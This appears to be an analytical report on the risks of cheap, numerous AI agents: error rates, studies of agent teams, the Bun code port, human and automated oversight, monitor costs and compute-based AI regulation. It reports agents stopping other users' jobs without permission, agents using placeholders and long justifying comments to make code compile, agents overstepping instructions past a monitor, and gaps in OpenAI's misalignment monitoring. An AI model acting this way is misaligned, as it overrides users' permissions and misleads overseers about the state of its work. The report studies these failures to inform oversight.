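A billion tasks a day is well within the hardware estimate. About 42 million agents could do it if each finished one task an hour, day and night.

Testing can't easily establish such low error rates. To be 95% confident that a rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million tests without a failure. At 10 cents a test, that costs $300,000. Showing that the rate is below one in 100 billion would take about 300 billion tests and cost $30 billion. If each test cost one-thirteenth as much, the total would still be about $2.3 billion.

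Some of these errors would replace human ones. If people make two serious errors per million tasks and agents make one, handing the work to agents halves the total. But when lower prices lead to work that nobody would have paid a person to do, the errors in that work add to the total.

### Copies of a model share its flaws

The average number of errors does not show how they are spread over time. If errors happened independently and averaged a thousand a day, nearly every day would have between 900 and 1,100, and companies could hire enough staff to handle them. But copies of one model may make the same mistake in response to the same event, such as a change to a popular website. A flaw that caused no errors for 999 days and a million on the next would have the same average, but no company could keep enough staff to handle a million errors in one day.

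*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes a flaw that recurred across copies of a model in a simulated medical clinic. Each caller had an agent, and 17 to 52 agents shared a full appointment calendar. When agents based on GPT-5.6 Terra had no way to message one another, some began sending empty replies. The test software shut down any agent that sent five in a row, and it shut down at least one agent in 118 of 120 runs. As a result, 75 calls went unanswered. They included callbacks from at least 63 urgent patients, none of whom got an appointment in time. No other model left a call unanswered under the same conditions.

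On average, about five to seven agents stopped in each run, so the copies did not all fail together. But because the flaw appeared in nearly every run, a clinic could not have avoided it by adding more copies of the same model.

One advantage of many agents sharing a model is that its developer can fix a flaw in every copy on its own servers at once. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model keep the flaw until their users install a new version.

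### When a team does worse than one agent

Agents can also behave differently in a group than alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) had either one agent or a team build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agent or team was told to make the software catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient.

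No software could meet the cost target without missing at least half of the sepsis cases. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and an average cost of $1,000 allowed treatment for only 14. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

The team had a manager and eight coders, all copies of the same model. The manager divided the job into eight parts, and the coders couldn't message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught about 17 fewer of the 28 cases than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but only 1 to 5 points for two other models.

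More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In the task of building a news recommender that balanced page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other models. Testing one agent alone therefore poorly predicts how a team of its copies will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Another model read the agents' records and noted whether any agent had tested the complete software, whether any had found harm to patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Across all five models, the single agent's average advantage was 24 points, but only 4 points after adjusting for these three behaviors. The model that read the records had access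 to each run's result, which might have influenced its judgments, though it had to support them with quotations. The same behaviors explained the gap much less well for the recommender.

A coder who stays within an assigned task is usually following instructions properly. But eight coders can each do this while nobody checks whether the finished software is safe.

Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that served different people. In one test, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers' agents competed to get changes into a software release before a deadline. The table compares one agent serving everyone with a team of agents, one per person, that could exchange messages. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the patient who lost the slot. The other figures are percentages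 of the best possible result.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

Larger teams left more agents idle. In the computing test, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. On average, 2.6 agents were active in the small teams and 1.6 in the large ones. Counting the agents that chips can run may therefore overstate how much work those agents would do.

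Some active agents also worked against one another. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs where this happened usually scored higher, so a better result for the group sometimes came at one user's expense.

### Can cheap agents check one another?

If agents are cheap, a company can pay for more of them to check the work of others. A checker that catches 90% of errors would reduce a thousand errors a day to a hundred, provided its blind spots were unrelated to those of the agent it checks. If shared blind spots made it miss half of the errors and it caught 90% of the rest, 550 would remain. A second copy of the same model is the cheapest checker to set up, but also the most likely to have the same blind spots.

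In different teams, Srinivasan and colleagues gave each coder a reviewer, had the coders review one another, or had the manager review everyone. None of these arrangements reliably closed the safety gap, even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models with the sepsis software but was unreliable overall. Every agent in a team used the same model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a different model would have been a better reviewer.

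Putting one agent in charge of safety worked better. The manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished software, let that coder change any file, and wrote a document of safety requirements for everyone. With these measures, the share of sepsis cases the team caught was on average 32 points higher than the ordinary team's, compared with a 24-point advantage for the single agent. The measures also nearly closed the gap on the recommender for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

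A leader also helped in Paliskara and colleagues' computing test. When the leader was told to put the most valuable jobs first, teams of four and eight did better than a single agent serving everyone, though teams of sixteen did not. In the clinic, clearer instructions were enough for the Opus 5 team to beat the single agent, which scored 84%. The team's score rose from 71% to 95% when every agent was told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call.

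When agents handled group food orders and travel bookings, they often placed the order before reading a message about what someone wanted, and having a leader did not help. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs with no changes, 46% succeeded. The success rate was 47% when only a leader could place the order, and 73% when a software rule blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

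Such a rule costs almost nothing to run and doesn't depend on another model's judgment. It can also work among agents that have no leader. A company can appoint a leader for its own agents, but strangers' agents that meet on a shared booking site may not have one, so the site's owner would have to build the rule into the site.

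## Can people still oversee agents that are this fast and numerous?

People can oversee an agent by approving each action before it happens, by stopping the agent while it works, or by reviewing its work afterward. A law or company policy that calls for "human oversight" could mean any of these. Approval fails first as agents get faster and more numerous, because someone has to review every action while the agent waits.

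Suppose an agent takes 120 actions an hour. A person needs 15 seconds to approve an action, two minutes to notice a problem and stop the agent, and five minutes to review an action properly afterward.

| | One agent | One agent, ten times faster | 100 of the faster agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People needed to approve every action | 0.5 | 5 | 500 |
| Actions before someone stops an agent | 4 | 40 | 40 each |
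| People needed to review 1% of actions | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |

A person can prevent harm by stopping an agent only if they react in time. Forty extra actions may not matter when an agent is drafting a document, but a single action can do harm if it deletes the wrong files. The number of agents matters most when copies of a model fail at the same time. If all 100 of the faster agents did so, they would take 4,000 actions in the two minutes before anyone stopped them.

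Reviewing work afterward stays practical longest as agents get faster and more numerous, because people can check a sample at their own pace. A reviewer who looks at 300 actions picked at random has a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of them, whether the agents took 100,000 actions or a billion. But catching rare failures takes far larger samples, and a later review can't undo some actions, such as sending an email.

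### A million lines of code in eleven days

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude agents to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, according to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). With one engineer supervising them, the agents finished in 11 days, translating an average of nearly 49,000 lines a day. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so his account is not neutral.

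Careful reading is much slower. In *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), Jason Cohen analyzed 2,500 reviews at Cisco and concluded that people who read more than about 500 lines of code an hour miss a significant share of the defects. At that rate, a day's worth of Bun code would take 97 hours to read, which is a full day's work for 12 people.

Even this understates the job, because 535,496 is the number of lines in the old code. The version Sumner merged into the main project added just over a million lines. A person reading 500 lines an hour, eight hours a day, would have read about 4% of them in 11 days.

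Nobody could have approved each change either. The agents saved their work in 6,502 batches. In the busiest hour they saved 695, or about one every five seconds.

Sumner relied on tests, AI reviewers and partial reading instead. Bun's existing test suite makes over a million checks and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the new version had to pass the same tests as the old one. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for reasons the code might fail. These reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner checked that they were catching real discrepancies, and read a lot of the old and new code side by side.

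Sumner also stepped in when the agents went wrong. About two minutes into one run, agents sharing a copy of the code began to disrupt one another's work, and Sumner had their instructions changed to forbid the commands that caused this. Later, some agents got code to compile by replacing broken parts with placeholders, and justified these workarounds in long comments. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

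The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all since fixed. It also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig release. Most of the regressions came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, Rust left a line out of the version that users run because the line was inside a check meant only for testing. A person comparing the two versions line by line could easily have missed that too.

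But Bun was unusually easy to check. Its tests already existed, and the old program showed what the new one should do. A company building new software has no earlier version to compare it with, and agents may write the tests as well as the code.

The AI work on the Bun port, including the AI reviews, cost about $165,000 at list prices. Having an engineer read the million new lines, at 500 lines an hour and $120 an hour (the rate Ord used), would have cost about $242,000. If AI became thirteen times cheaper, the AI work would cost less than $13,000, but the reading would still cost $242,000. Careful reading would then cost about 19 times as much as the AI work, up from about one and a half times.

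Cheap agents also give people more to review by doing work that nobody would otherwise have done. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take 18 months or more, because the original program keeps changing. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, thinks the realistic alternative to the AI rewrite was to keep the old code and go on fixing its bugs. That would not have given human reviewers a million new lines of code to read.

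### How people supervise coding agents

Many coding tools ask the user's permission before an agent runs a command or changes a file. People who answer many of these requests may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding tool, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users who approve nearly every request have little reason to study the next one closely.

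One remedy is for agents to ask users for permission less often. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that it had cut permission requests by 84% in its own work by running the agent in a "sandbox", which limits the files and websites it can reach. The user can then focus on actions outside those limits.

With experience, many users stop approving every action and step in only when something looks wrong. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, so experience might not explain the whole difference.

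Some agent-written code gets no recorded human review. Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an index still in development, examined 268 changes by AI agents that public software projects on GitHub had accepted. It found no human reviewer for 54.5% of them. With a sample this size, the true share could be about six percentage points higher or lower. Someone may still have read some of these changes before accepting them, without leaving a formal review.

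Large companies report more human involvement. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that developers review this code. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. But "steer" could cover anything from a one-line instruction to hours of close supervision. Even if the share stays at 88%, a fivefold rise in the number of changes would give people five times as many to deal with.

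At Anthropic, Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the team keeps the whole program in mind, and that one proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. So many rounds may catch more errors, but they leave a long record for a person to read in the morning. When something breaks, people who don't know the code may also take longer to fix it safely.

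Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, calls reviewing the next bottleneck in software development. It is hard to tell how serious the bottleneck is because most published figures record whether a person was involved, not how closely they looked. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that existing data, mostly tests of what AI can do, may not show whether human oversight of AI research can keep pace as the research speeds up, and they propose measures to fill this gap. For code, a useful measure would be how often reviewers find deliberately planted errors.

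### What happened in automated trading

Stock markets faced a similar problem years before AI agents. Trading programs that were fast but not intelligent could do enormous damage before anyone understood what was happening.

On May 6, 2010, an investment company used a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the US stock market, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by how much others were trading, regardless of price. According to a joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, it sold all the contracts in about 20 minutes. In another large sale during the previous 12 months, the company had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price into account.

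Other firms' programs passed the contracts back and forth, trading more than 27,000 in 14 seconds. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold even faster. Share indexes that were already down about 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, in what became known as the Flash Crash. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Some shares continued to trade at prices as low as a cent or as high as $100,000 until about 3 p.m. Researchers still disagree about how much the selling program contributed to the crash. A British trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market that day.

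Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still held old code, which the update accidentally reactivated. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders to the market, or about 1,500 a second.

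Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, employees knew something was wrong but didn't know what to switch off. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those to malfunction too.

Regulators responded with automatic limits. Within weeks of the Flash Crash, US exchanges began to pause trading for five minutes in any major stock whose price moved 10% in five minutes. A system introduced in 2013 blocks trades outside a moving price range and pauses the stock if its price stays at the edge of that range for 15 seconds. Regulators also tightened the limits that halt the whole market, so trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%. Since 2011, another rule has required brokers to check orders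 automatically before sending them. It was already in force when Knight failed, and the SEC fined the firm $12 million for breaking it.

Under these rules, machines stop trading while people work out what went wrong. But halts can also cause problems. On August 24, 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 stocks and funds, which made it harder for traders to tell what some funds were worth.

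A similar brake on AI agents would be harder to design. A sudden 10% fall in a share price is easy to detect and a clear reason to pause trading, while a coding agent's mistake may look like ordinary work. Exchanges also canceled more than 20,000 of the worst trades after the Flash Crash, but an agent's mistake may be impossible to reverse. Simple limits can still help, such as a cap on how much money an agent can spend or how many files it can delete in an hour.

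### Monitoring gets cheaper too

Models can also monitor agents, and the price of this monitoring falls along with the price of the agents' work:

oversight share = cost of oversight ÷ cost of the agents' work

If an agent costs $10 to run and its monitor costs $1, the monitor costs 10% as much as the agent. If both prices fall thirteenfold, the agent costs 77 cents and the monitor just under 8 cents, which is still 10%. A company that could afford to have a model check everything before the price cut can still afford it afterward, even if it runs thirteen times as many agents.

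Monitoring can also be much cheaper than the work. The 50-step job in the second section cost $2.29 with Fable 5.2. A second copy of Fable 5.2 could read the 125,000 tokens of new and written text once and write a 2,000-token report for $1.08, or 47% of the job's cost. One of the small models priced at $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens could do the same for about 1.4 cents, or 0.6%, although it might miss more. If the small model read everything and sent one job in twenty to Fable 5.2, monitoring would cost about 7 cents a job on average, or 3%.

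OpenAI also monitors its own agents with several automated layers. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes that read signals inside the model, then a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation, after which people respond. Such a system can cover far more actions than people could read, but METR's October review found gaps in it, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched all the gaps affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated the patches.

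### Costs that don't fall with token prices

Oversight stays a constant share of the cost only while models do all of it. Suppose an employee also has to judge what the monitor flags, and their time costs 50 cents per $10 job, averaged over all jobs.

| | Before the price fall | After a thirteenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | $10.00 | $0.77 |
| Automated monitor | $1.00 | $0.08 |
| Person judging flags | $0.50 | $0.50 |
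| Oversight share | 15% | 75% |

Each job is still much cheaper than before, so the company could afford to keep the person. But if it spent the same $1,000 on agents, it could run 1,300 jobs instead of 100, and the bill for human judgment would rise from $50 to $650, an increase that a manager looking for savings would probably notice.

Checks can also slow agents down. If each step takes 10 seconds and the agent has to wait two seconds for a monitor to approve it, the work takes 20% longer. If a fast mode cuts the step to four seconds, the same check adds 50%. Customers pay double for fast modes, so they may be reluctant to give up some of that speed. A monitor that runs in parallel with the agent avoids the delay but may detect a harmful action only after it has happened.

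False alarms grow with the number of actions. In March 2026, Anthropic described an automatic monitor for Claude Code that wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in ordinary use. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. At a million actions a day, a 0.4% false-alarm rate would produce about 4,000 false alarms. Reviewing each for five minutes would take 42 people working eight-hour days. At 10 million actions a day, it would take about 420 people, and keeping the number at 42 would require a monitor with a tenth of the false-alarm rate.

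Anthropic avoids much of this work by telling the agent that the monitor has blocked an action and letting it look for a safer approach. That works for routine mistakes, but a person still has to investigate a suspected break-in.

Security teams already see many false alarms from ordinary use of AI. A coding agent that reads stored passwords and opens network connections can look like an intruder. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts rose 685% between February and June. Of about 73,000 such alerts, 94.1% were noise, 5.8% were genuine risks and 0.02% were real attacks. The figures seem to come from a security provider's own customers, so they may not represent companies in general.

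These percentages imply about 15 real attacks. At five minutes an alert, people would need about 6,100 hours to review the whole set, or roughly 400 hours for each attack. They would also find more than 4,000 genuine risks, such as agents running with their safeguards turned off. AI-related alerts were only 0.43% of all alerts, too few to have overwhelmed these teams on their own.

Companies can save the most human time by asking people to approve only irreversible actions. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions it examined were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At a million actions a day, people would have to approve 8,000. At 15 seconds each, this would take about 33 hours, or a day's work for four or five people. At a billion actions a day, the same policy would need more than 4,000 people.

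## Do rules aimed at the most capable models miss efficiency gains?

If a developer cuts a model's price tenfold and changes nothing else, none of the main AI safety laws in the European Union, California or New York specifically requires a new assessment. Whether these laws apply to a model depends mostly on how much computing was used to train it, while developers' own safety policies are based on what it can do.

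| Rule | What it measures | Effect of a tenfold price cut |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Training above 10^25 operations, or a decision that can take account of user numbers | Nothing automatic, but more users could lead to a decision |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Whether a system has a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants | None |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations, and the developer's revenue | None |
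| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California, from January 2027 | None |
| Developers' safety frameworks | Whether a model has certain dangerous abilities | Usually none |

### What the laws say

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

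The European Commission can also add a model below that line to the group, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, level of autonomy and number of registered users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

The closest these laws come to a price threshold is a threshold for the number of users. Suppose a model has 4,000 registered business users in the EU, and a tenfold price cut brings in another 8,000. The model would then pass the 10,000 users at which the Commission can presume a high market impact, though the Commission would still have to decide whether the model poses a systemic risk. An open-weight model could spread just as widely without reaching that threshold, because people who download it don't have to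 register with anyone.

A model above the 10^25 threshold keeps the same legal status after a price cut, but its provider has a continuing duty to assess the risks of its use. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, under which they should update a model's safety report if its use changes materially. A tenfold price cut could easily change a model's use that much, but the provider would be the first to judge whether it had.

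Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems rather than powerful models. Makers of these systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. In 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this duty from August 2026 until as late as December 2027 for most high-risk uses. Oversight must suit the risk and the system's autonomy, but the article generally sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee.

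The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it. If each person needs a minute per match, 10,000 matches a day would take 333 hours of work, or 42 people working eight-hour days, however cheap the AI became.

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. According to the National Law Review, developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. The strictest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

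A price cut doesn't modify a model, so it requires no new report. But the law also requires large developers to explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A developer could use that explanation to commit to a new assessment after a large price cut, although the law doesn't require this.

SB 53 also leaves out most of the harm that cheap AI is likely to cause. It focuses on catastrophic risks, in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A million frauds that each cost a victim $2,000 would do $2 billion in damage, but no single fraud would come close to the $1 billion threshold.

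New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, but gives developers less time to report serious incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state and international rules up to June 2026 and found that the more ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. This helps explain why the laws resemble companies' own policies. If industry practice doesn't account for price, these laws probably won't either.

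### What developers' own frameworks say

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, explains that developers' safety frameworks specify in advance which abilities would be too dangerous without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training create and use biological weapons. Whether a model has such an ability does not depend on its price.

Some frameworks have come closer to measuring cost. Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, a model crossed a cyber threshold if it reduced the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks at least tenfold. But a tenfold cut in the price of AI might not meet that threshold. If an attack costs $10,000, of which $3,000 is for AI, the cut lowers the total to $7,300, a saving of 27%.

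In a later version of the framework, the threshold is instead whether a model adds expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on the number of attempted attacks, so a price cut could in principle push a model over this threshold. The developer would have to estimate how many more attempts the lower price would allow, which a capability test can't measure.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework also covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as releasing its weights. A very large price cut might qualify, but the framework doesn't mention price as an example.

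### Capable models can fall below the line

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4 that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10^26 operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing Anthropic's models needed.

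In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training, and calls this bad news for proposed international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" allows exceptions, and suggests that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more.

If Nesov is right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California law, but it doesn't have to publish transparency reports for its models below the threshold. It publishes safety reports on its models anyway. A less careful developer could release a similarly capable model and have no legal duty to report on it.

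Better algorithms will bring more models below any fixed compute threshold. Pilz, Heim and Brown's study of falling training costs cites an estimate that the computing needed to train an image classifier to a given accuracy halved every nine months. If language models followed the same trend, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in two and a half years, which would put it at the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk as well.

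Training compute is also a poor guide to how cheap a model is to run. For most language models:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A training-compute threshold treats two models the same if they took the same number of operations to train, even if one costs less to run. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, and so does training one with half as many parameters on twice as many tokens. The second model costs about half as much to run per token, so a developer who expects heavy use has a good reason to choose it.

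Under California's revenue test, a company can even face fewer duties as use of its models grows. Suppose a company that sells only AI earns $600 million a year and cuts its prices by 90%. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, use grows 3.2-fold but revenue drops to $190 million. The law's strictest duties would no longer apply to the company the following year.

Regulators could lower the training threshold. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that a law cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It also acknowledged that training dangerous models may eventually need less computing, in which case a threshold based on capability might make sense.

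In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, raises the main objection, that a 10^25 cutoff could burden smaller developers and help richer laboratories. But Anthropic's revenue and spending tests would exempt most small companies. Sacks also put the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, more than ten times the figure Kaplan gave for most Claude models four days later. Regulators who rely on estimates that are ten times too high may set a threshold that misses many of the models they want to cover.

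Rules could also use a model's pretraining loss, which measures how well it predicts text after the first stage of training. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to common limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computing, so it would catch some models that a compute threshold misses. However, Kaplan points out that it doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, where models learn skills such as coding. It also doesn't reflect the price of running a model.

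### Small models and familiar crimes

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which are probably far too small for the training thresholds to cover. Puri, a researcher at RAND, collected benchmark scores for more than 5,000 open models. The size a model needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. The best of these models scored only 52%, and some developers may have tuned their models to do well on these tests, so the result doesn't show that small models had caught up with large ones in general.

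Puri then estimated the computing needed to repeat real campaigns of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and fake images. Puri broke each campaign into tasks, such as writing a post or generating a picture, and measured what each task required on an Nvidia V100, an older data-center chip. Ten V100s would have been enough for any of the campaigns, and a buyer could get them on eBay for a few thousand dollars. Puri cautions that nobody has fully shown that models this small could carry out all the campaigns successfully.

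If regulators set a computing limit low enough to stop the harmful campaigns, they would stop ordinary work too. Puri also measured ordinary jobs, such as transcribing customer calls, predicting the shapes of proteins and training a system that recommends products, and each needed more computing than any of the campaigns.

These results support the argument that current rules miss some risks, but they also show why rules for powerful models are the wrong way to address them. Email fraud was already cheap years ago with models that no government would have thought worth regulating. Laws against fraud, better spam filters and checks on payments apply whichever model the criminal uses.

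### Why watching the largest developers gives warning

Pilz and colleagues make the best case for aiming rules at the most capable models. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion today, and better chips and algorithms cut that cost tenfold every two years. Through what is called the access effect, a company with $100 million can reach the ability in two years, and a group with $10 million can reach it in four.

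Meanwhile, the largest developer keeps spending $1 billion. In two years, that budget buys a model that would cost $10 billion to train today, and in four years, one that would cost $100 billion. This is the performance effect, and because of it the largest developer usually reaches each new ability first. A government that tests this developer's models can learn about a danger before most people can cause it.

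Rules aimed at the most capable models remain useful as efficiency improves. A rule that alerts a government when an ability first appears has served much of its purpose, even if a later, cheaper model with the same ability falls below the threshold. The government still has to act on the warning and then track how far the ability has spread.

Pilz and colleagues identify several ways the warning could fail. Developers may not find every dangerous ability before release, and some abilities may first appear in specialized models that cost little to train. A government that monitored only the largest training runs would have missed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training it took about 10^20 operations, roughly a thousandth as many as GPT-3, a language model from the same year.

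The largest developers can also lose their advantage. If a fraud message already fools most of the people who can be fooled, a better model adds little, and everyone else can catch up. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. The largest developers would still have more computing power, which they could use to run more or faster copies of a model for defense.

The basic version of their model also assumes that people can use only AI models they train themselves. But once a company publishes an AI model's weights, everyone with suitable hardware can use it the same day. The best estimate of the warning time therefore comes from comparing open-weight models with closed ones.

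### How long the warning lasts

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. AISI's internal tests had put the gap at 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI had published by October, gives an estimate close to the upper end of AISI's July range.

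| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best at the time | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, three newer simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

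The last row comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same. In July it was unclear whether open-weight models would soon match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that they have, although neither it nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest of AISI's new networks.

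The gap between open and closed models depends on the test. AISI considers its July result on simulated networks weaker evidence than its result on short tasks, because it had fewer networks than tasks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the best closed models in general ability on December 3. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models*, covers 17 benchmarks and finds that the gap differs between public and private tests. Developers can tune a model to public questions, so public tests are a less reliable guide to how much time defenders have.

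These estimates compare ability, but open-weight models have often been much cheaper as well. AISI compared costs on the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which performed similarly on the short tasks, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. These figures use advertised prices on these easier tasks, so the saving on harder work may be smaller.

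A dangerous ability can therefore become public and cheap at the same time. Suppose an attack costs $50 per attempt with a new closed model and is profitable only at $5 or less. At the average rate of price decline from the second section, the price would take about 11 months to fall that far. An open-weight model with a saving like DeepSeek's could make the attack profitable as soon as it matched the closed model's capability, perhaps five months after the closed model's release. Attackers using the open-weight model would also avoid the closed developer's safeguards.

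### Publishing what dangerous abilities cost

The simplest reform would be for developers or government testers to publish the cost per success for each dangerous ability alongside the usual test score. Testers could repeat the calculation every few months with the cheapest model that can do the task. Defenders could treat a steep fall in cost as a warning that more attacks were likely, even if the best score had not changed.

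This would cost little, since testers already record token use. AISI's long runs cost $10 each on average. At that price, five attempts at each of the 96 tasks in its full set of short tests would cost $4,800 per model. Staff time would add to this, but most of the work of building the tests is done.

Developers have started to publish other figures about their work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much AI research the company's AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. It does not measure what a dangerous ability costs or how quickly a model can use it.

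The main objection is that a public price list could help attackers choose a model. Testers could reduce this risk by publishing broad ranges, such as "$10 to $100 per success", and giving the details only to governments and defenders. The figures would also leave out criminals' other costs, such as laundering money, so readers could mistake a cheap break-in for a profitable crime.

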